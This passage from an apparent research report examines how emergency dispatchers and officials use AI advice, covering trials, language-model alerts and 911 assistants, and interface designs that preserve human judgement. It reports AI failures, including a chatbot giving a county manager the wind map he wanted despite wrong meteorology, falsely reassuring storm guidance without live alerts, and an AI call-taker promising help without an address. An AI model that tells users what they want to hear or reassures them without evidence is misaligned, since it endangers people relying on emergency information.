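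AI can also suggest questions instead of recommending an answer. Fotland, Berge and colleagues tested this in *Impact of a Prototype Combining Recommender Functionality With Structured Documentation* (2026) with 22 Norwegian nurses who took calls from people acting out 15 medical cases. Five months later, the nurses handled the same cases with software that continually proposed eight questions. The medical quality of their calls rose from 6.83 to 7.16 on a ten-point scale, but they were no better at judging how urgently each patient needed help.

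With the software, nurses did less well at finding out where the patient was and at making sure the caller understood what to do next. The benefit was small even though the developers had trained the software on the 15 test cases and the nurses had seen those cases before. A tool that helps nurses ask about symptoms could still do harm if it distracts them from asking for the address.

### Officials need reasons they can defend

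Emergency officials usually have longer to decide than dispatchers, but they may have to justify the decision to superiors, courts or voters. In an experiment with 322 Chinese emergency officials, published in *Risk Analysis*, Zhong and Xu tested how this affects officials' use of AI. The recommendations varied in whether their reasoning matched how officials reason and whether their wording expressed empathy. Each official saw one of the four combinations.

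Officials were much more likely to adopt a recommendation when its reasoning matched their own. Empathy had a weaker, separate effect. Zhong and Xu suggest that familiar reasoning gives officials a rationale they can defend, which reduces their worry about liability and uncertainty.

This is a sensible reason to want an explanation, but a poor test of whether the advice is right. For example, a flood forecast might contradict an official's experience because this year's snowpack is unlike any before. The correct recommendation might then be hard to defend because its reasoning is unfamiliar, while a wrong one based on the last flood would sound convincing. The experiment measured adoption, not accuracy, so it can't show whether officials chose better when the reasoning suited them.

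People may also follow advice selectively. In two experiments on public-sector decisions, participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. They were no more inclined to follow an algorithm's prediction than a human expert's. But in the second experiment, participants were inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether it came from an algorithm or a human.

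These experiments tested judgements about schools, so they don't establish that emergency officials behave the same way, but they do identify a problem that an average rate of agreement would hide. Spangler and colleagues found no sign that their model's scores were biased by patients' age or sex. But even fair scores can lead to unfair dispatching if staff accept them for some patients and overrule them for others. An agency can check for this by comparing override rates across neighbourhoods and groups of callers.

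### AI as an adviser or as a threat

The political scientist Christopher Whyte has run several crisis simulations with professionals. The AI plays different roles in them, so they are easy to misread. In *Artificial Intelligence and the “Great Machine” Problem* (2025), he reports that participants became wary and less assertive when AI was shaping events, but not when it was absent or had only a limited role.

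The AI in this simulation was part of the threat. According to the VCU Wilder School, where Whyte teaches, almost 700 emergency management and security professionals from four countries faced foreign interference in an election. Some faced human hackers, others hackers with AI tools, and a third group learned that an AI program was directing the attack. The third group doubted their training, hesitated and asked for more intelligence. This shows how professionals react to an unfamiliar opponent, but not whether they would trust an AI flood forecast.

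A small group believed that AI could eventually replace their profession entirely. They acted without restraint and made decisions that contradicted their training. Whyte considers this the most worrying result. But the researchers didn't assign people their beliefs, so something else about this group may explain its behaviour.

*Bolts from the blue*, a separate article by Whyte that is more relevant to AI advice, compares crises with no AI, with AI as a decision-support tool and with AI that has authority to decide for itself. According to the VCU Wilder School, military and policy professionals in two simulations behaved much as they would in a traditional crisis when AI was only a tactical aid. When AI was in charge of several areas, they hesitated, felt less certain and asked for more intelligence.

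Asking for more information is prudent only if enough time remains to act on it, as with the hospital that could wait for a new flood forecast. The simulations show that giving AI more authority can slow people down, but an agency can't tell from them whether the delay would improve its decisions.

### How much evidence comes from real emergencies?

Very little of this literature follows AI advice through to a real decision. Lee and colleagues searched for studies of AI in emergency medical call-taking and dispatch published between January 2021 and August 2026. They found 18:

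| Kind of study | Number |
|---|---|
| Randomised trial during live dispatch | 2 |
| Later analysis of a system already in use | 2 |
| New model tested on past data | 11 |
| Simulated calls or scenarios | 3 |

The two randomised trials are those from Copenhagen and Sweden. None of the 11 studies of new models tested the model on independent data from elsewhere or checked whether its probabilities were calibrated.

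Models don't always outperform dispatchers, even on past data. In one study that Lee and colleagues reviewed, a model was right 75.0% of the time and dispatchers were right 76.8% of the time. In another, a model made fewer unnecessary high-priority classifications than call-centre specialists but underestimated urgency more often (8.1% of cases versus 6.7%). Which is safer depends on how much more harm an underestimate does than an overestimate.

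*Use of artificial intelligence in the out-of-hospital care settings* (Miles, Brady and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 236 publications from 2013 to 2024, 32 of which concerned dispatch. Fewer than 15% reported a working deployment, and fewer than 5%, or at most 11 publications, documented sustained use with an evaluation. Many of the others describe promising methods for routing or positioning ambulances. Calculated reductions in response time show what these methods could achieve, but the results may differ when dispatchers overrule the advice in complex events.

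Research on larger disasters is even further removed from the decisions of an operations centre. *Human-AI Use Patterns for Decision-Making in Disaster Scenarios* (Domfeh and Dancy, 2025) reviewed 51 studies. It was meant to exclude purely theoretical work, but several of the studies it describes are mainly conceptual frameworks. One of the more practical examples is AIDR, a platform that combines volunteers' labels with machine learning to sort social media posts during a crisis. After an earthquake in Pakistan, it scored 80% on a standard measure of classification, which means it would rank a relevant post above an irrelevant one about 80% of the time. The score does not measure whether rescuers who read the posts reached anyone sooner.

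## What changes when the adviser is a language model?

The ambulance tools in the Copenhagen and Swedish trials each produced one kind of output, an alert or a mark beside a patient. A language model can write almost any kind of text, so an agency may use one product to summarise reports, draft an evacuation message and answer residents' questions about it. This range appeals to agencies with few staff, but it makes testing harder, because a model that writes excellent alerts may have no information about the storm.

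### What agencies use them for

Call centres for 911, the US emergency number, have gone furthest in adopting AI. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reports that 42% of them are using, piloting or evaluating it, so the figure includes both centres that rely on AI every day and centres that are only evaluating it. The 740 professionals surveyed wanted AI to start with routine work such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls.

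Snohomish County, Washington, has had an AI assistant called Ava on its non-emergency line since 2024. Ava has handled more than 220,000 calls and transfers real emergencies to a dispatcher, according to KIRO 7's *Snohomish County using AI to help dispatchers with 911 calls*. Norfolk, Virginia, started a similar service in September 2026. It also answers questions about where the shelters are and whether people need to evacuate before a storm, according to WVTF's *Calling Norfolk police for something that's not an emergency?* (2026), so a wrong answer could put someone in danger even on a non-emergency line. The service handles more than 40% of the line's calls, WTKR's *Norfolk uses artificial intelligence to handle thousands of non-emergency calls* reports, but the city has no data yet showing that emergency response is faster. In San Diego County, callers who still needed a dispatcher waited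 an average of 128 seconds on one Tuesday after the launch, compared with 211 seconds on the same day a year earlier (Figueroa, 2026, *Calif. sheriff's department to answer non-emergency calls with AI*), although a comparison of two single days is weak evidence of a trend.

New Orleans lets AI answer some 911 calls. When someone calls from within 200 metres of a crash that dispatchers have already logged, the assistant asks whether they are calling about it. It handles 15 to 18 of every 20 calls about a single accident, according to IBTimes UK's *New Orleans Confirms AI Is Now Answering Certain 911 Calls*. The city's 911 district audited every call during the trial phase and said all were "processed properly", but did not define the phrase. Even 1,000 audited calls with no errors would not rule out a true error rate of about 0.3%.

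Help for dispatchers during live emergencies is mostly at an earlier stage. Snohomish County is piloting Cora, which follows 911 calls and ticks off the details the dispatcher has collected but does not speak to the caller, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Snohomish County 911 among the first in the nation to use AI*. Urban Milwaukee's *Milwaukee Infusing AI Into 911 Emergency Calls* (2026) reports that Milwaukee uses AI to train operators and review recorded calls, but not during live calls. *Empowering 9-1-1 Calltaking Training with Generative AI* (2026) describes a deployed training system that simulates callers in 57 types of incident and checks, for example, whether the trainee obtains an address within the first three turns. Training is a sensible place to begin because an unrealistic simulated caller can spoil a lesson without affecting a real rescue.

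Emergency operations centres are further behind. EM1, a startup, has contracts with about a hundred agencies and school districts. They use its model for plans and internal preparation, and none has automated its severe weather alerts, according to Grist. A Texas A&M tool sorts social media posts by the kind of help or damage they describe. It has not yet operated in a live disaster, though the team hopes to turn it into an agent that officials can question (Texas A&M University's *Researchers develop AI tool to improve crisis communication* (2026)).

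### How the errors differ from a forecast's

A language model writes its answer one small piece of text at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next piece, given the user's request and the text so far, and selects one of the more likely ones. These probabilities describe wording, so a model may give "rising" a 90% probability after "the river is" without a reading from any gauge. That figure does not mean there is a 90% chance that the river is rising.

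A language model writes by continuing text, so a wrong answer reads as smoothly as a right one. Where the model lacks a fact, it may make up something plausible, such as a shelter that doesn't exist. The user's request is part of the text it continues, so the request can also pull the answer toward what the user seems to want. DeepMind's cyclone model can't invent a shelter. It can put a hurricane in the wrong place, but the Hurricane Center will later measure how far off the forecast was. An official can ask a chatbot how sure it is and receive "80%", but that number means little unless someone has tested how often the chatbot is right when it gives that figure.

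Machine-written situation reports can look complete while leaving out most of the official figures. Kumar (2026), in *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded*, scored 121 human and 261 machine-written reports on five disasters against a list of 15 kinds of information found in professional humanitarian reports. For Cyclone Idai, the best machine method scored 0.827 for completeness, against a human benchmark of 0.821, a difference that chance could easily explain. Yet across the three main disasters, the machine reports reproduced only 5.4% to 11.0% of the official figures published the same day. A missing figure is less dangerous than an invented one, and a model can only repeat numbers that its sources contain. But a hurried reader who sees text under every heading may not notice that the official death toll is missing.

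Citations help only partly. In *A Large-Language-Model Framework for Automated Humanitarian Situation Reporting* (2025), 13 annotators checked 983 claims against the documents the system cited. The documents fully supported 76.4% of the claims and partly supported another 5.9%. The researchers classed 3.0% of the citations as hallucinations (invented content). An unsupported claim may still be true, but readers cannot confirm it from the cited document.

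The documents can also be wrong. *LLM-based uncertainty assessment of social media situational signals for crisis reporting* (2026) points out that automated reporting systems usually select posts by topic without judging whether their claims are plausible, although early reports in a disaster are often exaggerated or contradictory. An accurate summary of a false rumour repeats the false claim in wording that no longer sounds like a rumour.

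### Calm answers during a real warning

Missing data can do more harm than a lack of skill in the model. For *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance*, Fadurudeen (2026) replayed real National Weather Service alerts through an assistant that advises people how to prepare. The model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, received each case with or without the official alerts and with different instructions.

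| What the model received | Calm answer during an active alert | Any alarm on a quiet day | Moderate or greater alarm on a quiet day |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alerts | 26 of 69 (37.7%) | 96.9% | 46.9% |
| No alerts, but an instruction to admit this | 31 of 69 (44.9%) | 100% | 46.9% |
| Alerts, with neutral instructions | 0 of 69 | 87.5% | 3.1% |
| Alerts, with the product's full instructions | 0 of 66 | 0% | 0% |

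The calm answers described ordinary conditions or said there was no immediate threat, but none stated outright that there was no alert. Without the alerts, the model often understated the danger in dangerous weather and overstated it in fine weather, as one would expect if it was guessing.

Simply instructing the model to admit that it couldn't see live alerts did not reduce false reassurance. Of the 69 answers given under this instruction, 12 included the admission, and falsely reassuring answers became slightly more common, though the increase could be due to chance. An automated keyword check wrongly indicated that the instruction had cut false reassurance from 21.7% to 5.8%. Across the whole study, the check caught only four of the 57 falsely reassuring answers that a human reader found.

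Fadurudeen built the assistant, was the only person to label its answers, and settled the categories after a first round of labelling. In that first round, the full product's rate of false reassurance was 9.1%, so the zero in the last row is less certain than it looks. These labelling choices are less likely to account for the large gap between answers with and without alerts. The cases also included no alerts of the highest severity and probably too few short-lived ones such as tornado warnings, because the computer collecting them was in sleep mode 77% of the time.

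Supplying data also causes failures. Ten "tsunami warnings" in an early version of the test set were actually Weather Service test messages. The full product also returned nothing in three of the 69 alert cases, probably because long answers exceeded a length limit. Residents in the most complicated situations may be the most likely to need long answers. A more capable model would still have the basic problem, because it can't take account of an evacuation order it has no access to.

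### A wind map and a flood alert

In one case involving Hurricane Isaias, a chatbot seems to have given an official what he wanted. Laura Myers, who directs the University of Alabama's Center for Advanced Public Safety, told Grist in October 2026 that a meteorologist had called her after the storm about a graphic published by a county emergency manager. The manager had used a chatbot to make the graphic, which showed where Isaias might hit the Alabama coast with a "sting jet", a term that normally describes a narrow stream of descending wind in mid-latitude storms. He wanted local stakeholders to focus on the danger to the county. "It did what he wanted it to do," Myers said, but the meteorology was wrong.

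This is one second-hand account, so it can't show how often models produce what their users want. Without the chatbot, the manager might still have drawn a bad map, but he would have had to choose the winds and the places himself, and might have noticed that he had no basis for them. The chatbot let him skip that step and made the map look professional.

The same article gives an example in the chatbot's favour. As the San Juan River flooded, a New Mexico county sent an alert that began "Breeched banks" and told people to evacuate without saying who or where. Jeannette Sutton, a disaster researcher at the University at Albany, asked EM1's model to revise the alert, and it did so in a few seconds.

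| | County's alert | Model's version | Left for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | Not named | San Juan County | Nothing |
| Place of the flood | Not named | Blank | Fill in the location |
| Who should leave | Not stated | Blank | Decide the area |
| What to do | Evacuate now | Leave for higher ground, keep out of floodwater | Check that people can get there safely |
| Shelter | McGee Park, for people, pets and RVs | McGee Park, for people and pets | Confirm that it is open, put the RVs back |
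| Source of updates | Not stated | Blank | Name one |

The model supplied the parts common to every good flood alert. It left blanks for the details of this flood, including the evacuation area, which is the actual decision. The revision also dropped the word "RV", an omission that matters to people who live in one. Sutton judged the revision far better, and it is plainly clearer, but she is not an independent judge because EM1 trained the model on her research.

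The blanks may be the draft's best feature, because somebody has to look up the facts to fill them in. A chatbot that inserted a plausible road name would have produced a smoother and more dangerous message. The New Mexico chatbot improved the wording and left the county to supply the missing facts, whereas the Alabama manager relied on a model for a fact about the weather.

### Unofficial use and the novice's problem

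Most emergency management agencies don't permit staff to use generative AI, according to Grist, but every expert it interviewed was certain that many staff use it anyway. Sarah Miller, who teaches emergency management at Pierce College, said that people use personal or free accounts. Sutton said that trainees often show her good alerts they drafted in seconds with ChatGPT or Gemini. Nobody has measured how common this is. A ban that staff ignore may be worse than permission with conditions, because the agency has no record of the request or the draft and can't require a second person to read the draft.

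The case for letting novices use chatbots is strong. Rob Dale, who runs emergency management in Ingham County, Michigan, argues that AI would probably do better than an official who has sent only one alert, 15 years ago, and now has a chemical plume approaching and a ringing phone. He would still want to control the sending himself. The objection is that an inexperienced official in a hurry can't tell a good draft from a bad one.

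Novices can gain far more than experts from a language model and still send out bad alerts more often. Suppose, using invented numbers, that experts working alone make a serious mistake in 5% of alerts and novices in 40%, while 10% of the model's drafts contain one. If experts catch 80% of the model's mistakes, 2% of their alerts go out wrong, down from 5%. If novices catch only 10%, 9% of theirs go out wrong, down from 40% but still more than four times the experts' rate.

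The remaining mistakes may also be harder for others to spot. A resident who receives an alert with a misspelling such as "Breeched banks" can tell that the sender was rushed and may look for confirmation, but a well-written alert that names the wrong side of the river has no such warning sign. Novices should therefore benefit most when the model improves the writing and someone with local knowledge supplies the facts.

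### AI call-takers and simulated dispatchers

Members of the public are usually novices too. *Human-AI Communication in First Aid Response* (Grace, Son and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 25 people without first aid training each tried to treat a mannequin with a pumping shoulder wound. An old version of ChatGPT, acting as a 911 call-taker, guided them by phone. Evaluators scored the first aid from 1 to 5, where 3 or more meant the person had controlled the bleeding. Only five people scored 3 or more.

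Those five rated their trust in the AI at 18 out of 25 on average, and the 20 who failed rated it at 18.6. Participants mostly answered its questions and followed its instructions, and many who had failed praised its clear advice.

The model gave inconsistent instructions. It told 96% of the 25 participants to press on the wound, but only 72% to keep pressing. In one conversation that Grace and colleagues reproduce, it told the caller that emergency services were on the way without having asked for an address. The model's setup implied that responders would come, which partly excuses the error, but on a real call nobody would have known where to send them.

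The experiment took place in early 2024, and newer models would probably give better instructions. It also had no group with a human call-taker, so some of the 20 might have failed even with one. People who succeeded and people who failed received mostly the same advice, which suggests that people can hear an instruction and still fail to carry it out.

This limits what can be concluded from a much more impressive result. Researchers built ChatCPR, an AI agent that coaches bystanders through CPR, and compared its instructions with those of dispatchers in 12 recorded 911 calls. UC San Diego's *AI-Powered CPR Coach Outperforms 911 Dispatchers in Guiding Bystander Resuscitation* gives the results:

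| Share of steps in the guidelines | ChatCPR | Dispatchers |
|---|---|---|
| Basic steps | 100% | 85% |
| Advanced steps | 99% | 63% |

General chatbots averaged 90% and 70%, but on simulated emergencies, so their scores aren't directly comparable with the dispatchers'. ChatCPR did better than general chatbots because the researchers built it around dispatcher training materials and corrected specific failures, which is a good argument against improvising with a personal chatbot account. The test scored the instructions, not how well anyone performed chest compressions. The dispatchers had also been managing a frightened caller and other tasks, while ChatCPR only had to produce instructions. The researchers present ChatCPR as support for dispatchers and call for real-world trials.

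*DispatchMAS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) simulated both sides of emergency calls, with one language model playing the caller and another the dispatcher. The researchers generated 100 calls from 50 hospital records, using two different callers for each patient. The dispatcher model looked up the relevant emergency protocol at each turn. Four physicians rated the transcripts. The simulated dispatcher contacted the right additional services in 94% of calls, gave advice in 91% and told the caller to ring back if necessary in 97%.

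Every caller was at "123 Main Street", so the simulation hardly tested the task of finding someone who doesn't know where they are. Li and colleagues did not measure how often the models invented facts, and the physicians differed significantly on whether the dispatcher had contacted the right services, which is the measure that produced the 94%. The study also had no human dispatcher for comparison. The simulation is more useful for trying out protocols, as Li and colleagues intend. For instance, asking one question at a time worked better than asking several at once, and a call centre could test that finding with real staff.

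Deciding how urgent a call is may be harder for a model than following a protocol. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* compared seven models with physicians on 39,375 patients at a Greek hospital, and the best model chose the same urgency level as the physicians 61.7% of the time. Physicians can be wrong too, and hospital staff, unlike call-takers, can see the patient. Still, a call centre that lets an assistant rank waiting callers should test how well it ranks them separately from how well it talks to them.

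### Does checking cost more time than the model saves?

None of these studies or agencies has timed the checking itself, but some of their figures allow a rough estimate. In Sparks, Nevada, an AI assistant handled about 1,500 calls and 50 hours of talk in its first two weeks, according to Police1's *How AI is helping a Nevada police department reduce non-emergency dispatch calls*. That is two minutes a call. Suppose dispatchers would have spent the same time on those calls:

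| Check on every call | Staff time | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 hours | 50 hours |
| Read a 30-second summary | 12.5 hours | 37.5 hours |
| Listen to the whole recording | 50 hours | 0 hours |

A summary written by the assistant may omit the same detail that the assistant missed on the phone. Staff at a centre could read every summary and listen to a random sample of recordings, which would take a few hours and show how far to trust the summaries.

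Situation reports are slower to check. Suppose an official needs an hour to write one with 40 claims, and a minute to check each claim in a model's draft. Checking every claim would save about 20 minutes. Checking only five would save almost an hour. But if 76.4% of the claims are fully supported, as in the humanitarian test, about nine are not. Five random checks would find at least one of those nine about 74% of the time and leave most of the others in the report. An official with little time should therefore first check the claims that a decision depends on, such as which bridge is open.

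A short alert takes less time to check because it contains only a few facts, which the official sending it should already know. Machine translations are harder to check. Court, Downing and Elsner (2026), in *LLMs in the Real World*, describe a US city whose 911 centre offers machine translation of text messages in 55 languages. The dispatcher sees the original and the translation side by side but typically can't read the original. The person texting sees neither the translation nor a notice that a machine is producing it.

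When two native speakers tried the service, both had trouble. It supported only formal Arabic, which people rarely use in text messages, and it supported Nepali only in its traditional script, although most local Nepali speakers text in the Latin alphabet. The supplier had given staff no evaluation data, and no human translator reviewed the messages, even afterwards. If the person can safely talk, the dispatcher could check a doubtful message by asking them to phone and bringing in one of the interpreters the city already provides for voice calls. Someone hiding from an attacker can't phone, so the dispatcher has to act on a translation that nobody in the room can check against the original.

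## Which design choices keep human judgement in the decision?

A person's judgement is meaningful if they have the time, information, skill and authority to decide differently from the AI, and sometimes do so correctly. Formal permission to overrule the AI is not enough. For example, a dispatcher who can't read Nepali may be allowed to reject a machine translation of a Nepali text message, but has no basis for doing so.

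Officials can fail this test in several ways. The Skagit County commissioners had the authority and several hours to question a flood forecast, but it gave only a single crest height, which left them little to judge it by. A duty officer might see every model run but lack the authority to act on a doubt. The test also requires officials to be correct at least some of the time, because a person who meets every other requirement may still approve everything. If the AI has never been wrong, nobody can tell a careful reviewer from one who approves its output without checking.

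Expertise offers limited protection against wrong AI advice. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compares tutors with members of the public on decisions about tutoring. When the AI suggested a wrong answer without explanation, the tutors were wrong 66.0% of the time and the public 75.5%. When the AI gave written reasons for its wrong answer, the two groups no longer differed significantly.

The time available determines which designs can help. With days to decide, officials can compare forecasts from different models. With minutes, someone can make perhaps one check, and only if the agency has prepared it. With seconds, nobody can review anything, so people have to use their judgement beforehand, when they set the system's rules.

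### Probabilities and ranges

A recommendation to evacuate combines a forecast with a judgement about the stakes. If the system reports a probability instead, the people deciding can weigh the stakes themselves, so a hospital and a school district can use the same forecast even if their stakes differ.

LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, tested the difference with 284 people on the same kind of nightly road-salting decision as the false-alarm experiment. Salting cost $1,000 and an unsalted road that froze cost $6,000, so salting was worthwhile when the chance of freezing was at least 17%. Everyone saw the expected temperature. Some also saw the chance of freezing, and others saw a recommendation that applied the 17% rule. The table covers the 150 people who started with the more accurate forecasts. The shortfall is how much worse their choices were, on average,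 than the best choices given the probabilities, so luck doesn't affect it.

| Shown with the temperature | Shortfall per night | Trust, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of freezing, as days out of 100 | $205 | 2.8 |
| Chance of freezing, as a percentage | $223 | 2.6 |
| Recommendation | $293 | 2.2 |
| Nothing | $330 | 2.1 |

People who received recommendations did not do significantly better than those who saw only the temperature, even though anyone who followed every recommendation would have had no shortfall. In another experiment, LeClerc explained the arithmetic behind the recommendations to some people and the long-run benefit of the recommendations to others. Neither explanation improved decisions overall.

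Showing probabilities gave no significant benefit to people who started with the less accurate forecasts. It also made people less likely to act when the risk was low: when the chance of freezing was between 17% and 23%, people who saw it salted less often than people who didn't. Only two of the 155 people shown probabilities reported weighing the cost of salting against the penalty, and those who described a cut-off put it at around 30%. An agency should therefore display its action threshold next to the forecast. LeClerc found that a probability and a recommendation together led to clearly better decisions than the temperature alone.

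The area a tornado warning covers affects people's decisions, as does the probability it shows. *The Impact of Probabilistic Tornado Warnings on Risk Perceptions and Responses* (2024) reports that adding probabilities improved people's understanding and trust, but improved their decisions overall only when the warning was limited to places with a tornado probability of about 30% or more. When the threshold was 10%, people made better decisions where the probability was high and worse ones where it was low. Colour-coding caused several misunderstandings.

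A review of 25 years of research, described in the Met Office's *Why probability is the key to future weather forecasts*, concluded that forecasters were wrong to fear that probabilities would confuse the public. Forecasters used to withhold them for that reason. US tornado watches have included probabilities since 2006, and Dunham, Krocak and Prestley (2025), in *Tornado Watch Probabilities in Practice*, found that these perform very well. They add that emergency managers now see probabilities as very important to their work. However, in a national survey of US county emergency managers by Wernstedt, Roberts and colleagues, even experienced managers took the same mental shortcuts as the general population, and their choices changed with the format of the forecast.

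For questions such as what is wrong with a caller, a model can give a short list of possible answers instead of a range. A *prediction set* contains every answer that the model rates as plausible enough, so it gets longer when the model is less certain. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) reports that people were more accurate with these sets than with fixed-length lists in all three tasks tested. People were also fastest with prediction sets in two of the tasks, but in the third they were fastest with no list. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out, however, that the best way to use a set is not well defined. A dispatcher who sees "heart attack or panic attack", for example, still has to choose which to prepare for.

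Showing probabilities is one of the quickest safeguards to use, because a percentage takes only seconds to read. It suits floods, storms and other hazards for which an agency can set its threshold for acting in advance.

### Comparing rival forecasts

Before a hurricane or a river flood, officials often have time to look at several models. Suppose three models give a 5%, 10% and 45% chance of a flood. The average is 20%, so a school district that closes at a 25% chance of flooding should stay open if it trusts the models equally, but close if it prepares for the worst forecast. *More Forecasts, More (Decision) Problems* (Sarma, Hedayati and Kay, 2025) notes that decision theorists don't agree on which rule is right.

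Sarma and colleagues asked participants to decide whether to spend $1,000 on blankets for alpacas or risk losing $5,000 if the night turned freezing. Some saw every forecast as a separate curve, while others saw only the outer limits. When the forecasts were evenly spread, both groups gave more weight to the worst forecast than to the best. When most of the curves lay close together, people mainly followed the cluster and tended to discount the one that stood apart.

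Dismissing the outlier among several forecasts could be dangerous in a flood. If four of five forecasts come from similar AI models, the fifth may come from a physics model and be correct. A display could group similar models so that their agreement doesn't look like independent confirmation. Showing only the highest and lowest forecasts also avoids this problem, but it hides real agreement. With either display, someone still has to ask a forecaster why one model differs. County officials have time to do that two days before a hurricane, but a dispatcher doesn't during a call.

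### Why explanations help in some experiments and not in others

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) found that explanations did not help people reject wrong AI advice, even though an explanation should let people see when advice rests on a bad reason. In the study, 240 people judged used-car prices with an AI that was right 75% of the time. They rejected 40.0% of the wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that chance could easily produce. Explanations did raise the share of right advice that people followed, from 69.9% to 74.6%. People's accuracy rose because they followed a usually correct AI more often.

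Fluent explanations can give people false confidence in an AI's answers. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments with 301 people in which longer explanations from a language model increased participants' confidence in its answers but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 studies and concluded that explanations are often not enough to reduce automation bias.

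Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, got a different result using mazes. An AI that was right 80% of the time suggested which of four exits was correct, and for some people it also highlighted the path. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall. In the largest mazes, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong answers. In the smaller mazes, which were easier to solve unaided, the path made no clear difference. Written directions ("left, up, right") were no better than no explanation, even in the largest mazes. The 15 people who saw a version in which the path turned blue after crossing a wall accepted none of the AI's wrong answers.

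The best explanation for the conflicting results is that some AI answers take more effort to check than others. People can see a line cross a wall much faster than they can solve a large maze. By contrast, the reasons behind a car's price describe how the AI reached its answer, but the buyer still has to value the car to check it. Vasconcelos and colleagues also found that people accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct answer earned 50 cents instead of one cent, as one would expect if people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit.

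Explanations should therefore work best for emergency problems that are hard to solve but easy to verify. Finding an evacuation route for 5,000 people is difficult, but an official can see on a map that the route crosses a closed bridge. A statement that a district is at risk "because of rainfall and slope" gives the same official nothing to check. A visual explanation takes a few seconds to read, so it can be useful even when a decision is due within minutes. A page of reasons from a language model takes longer and may help less.

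### Observations beside the prediction

A gauge reading gives officials evidence that doesn't depend on the AI. But displaying the evidence isn't always enough. In the nursing study, marking the relevant patient data made little difference when the prediction was badly wrong.

A display may work better if it compares the forecast and the measurement directly, as in "Forecast for now: 28 feet. Measured: 25 feet", instead of showing a forecast crest in one corner of the screen and a gauge in another. The official then wouldn't have to work out that the two conflict. None of the experiments described here tested this in an operations centre, but *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) offers related evidence from question answering. It reports that explanations referring to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching between a person's answer and the AI's by 12%.

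The evidence has to be independent of the prediction. Mishra and colleagues showed some participants two separate AI assessments of each car, one based on photographs and the other on its specifications. The AI's overall advice was right 75% of the time whether or not these agreed, so agreement was no sign that the advice was right. People treated it as one anyway:

| When the two assessments agreed | Hidden from participants | Shown to participants |
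|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 37.5% | 25.0% |

Seeing the two assessments disagree changed almost nothing. Both came from the same AI model, so they could easily share a mistake. A second AI layer on a flood map could similarly reassure officials, just as a copied report looks like confirmation when its source is unknown. A camera at the bridge would be a better check on the prediction.

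Reading a measurement already on the screen takes seconds, while phoning a crew may take five minutes. Checking the screen suits decisions that leave time for one check, such as closing a road or sending boats to a street.

### Asking for a judgement before showing the advice

Doctors and pilots have long used checklists and deliberate pauses to interrupt hasty decisions. Researchers call such steps *cognitive forcing functions*, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026). *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) applied them to AI advice in an experiment with 199 people.

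Participants looked at photographs of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some people saw its advice and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, click a button to see the advice or wait 30 seconds for it. The table shows how often people identified the right ingredient, and combines these three steps because they had similar effects.

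| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong answer | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right answer overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing people to think made them more than three times as likely to be right when the AI was wrong, but they would still have done much better on those meals without any AI. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, which implies that they did slightly worse when the AI was right. The averages suggest that their accuracy on those meals fell from about 72% to 67%, which roughly cancelled the gain of 19 points on the quarter of meals where the AI was wrong.

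Later evidence is mixed. *First Impressions* (2026) cites a test in which guided reflection, combined with explanations, reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy in predicting diabetes. However, *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing steps did not reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The steps failed particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, and an agency can't assume that such people will never be on duty.

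People may also become attached to their first answers. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examines 206 cases in which one of 27 people answered first and then found that the AI disagreed. They switched to the AI's answer 81.8% of the time when they had been least confident and 35.9% when they had been most confident. Sticking with a confident answer is sensible if the confidence is justified, but if it isn't, asking people for their judgement first gives them another reason to reject good advice.

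Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, argues that even when a system withholds its recommendation, its explanation still supports only the option the system favours. Miller proposes giving people evidence for and against several hypotheses instead. At the burning depot in West, Texas, such a system would have shown the signs of an ordinary structure fire alongside the record of stored ammonium nitrate.

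Asking people to answer before they see the AI's advice takes extra time and causes some irritation. In the earlier experiment with alien patients, people working against a clock took 14 seconds longer per puzzle when they answered first. A hydrologist can easily spare that time to write down an expected crest before opening the AI forecast. But a dispatcher handling a possible cardiac arrest should not have to wait for advice, so this design belongs in decisions that allow at least several minutes.

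### When should the system stay silent?

A system can *abstain*, giving no advice when it is unsure. Whether this helps depends on how well people handle the cases it leaves to them. Suppose an AI is confident in 80 of 100 cases and gets 76 of those right, but would get only 12 of the other 20 right. If people would get 15 of those 20 right by themselves, abstaining raises the number of correct decisions from 88 to 91, but if they would get only 10 right, the number falls to 86.

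Cases that are hard for AI are often hard for people too. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which people followed AI advice more often when the system displayed high confidence. Their decisions didn't improve, because they also struggled with the cases where the AI's confidence was low. In the Swedish ambulance trial, dispatchers were about as accurate as the model when its confidence was low, so having the model abstain in those cases would probably have neither helped nor harmed. Abstention is most promising when people have information that the model lacks, such as a phone call from the scene.

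When a system reports nothing, people can also wrongly assume that nothing is happening, as the students probably did when they missed events that their automated flight aid failed to announce. A blank area on a flood map should therefore carry a label such as "No estimate: gauge offline".

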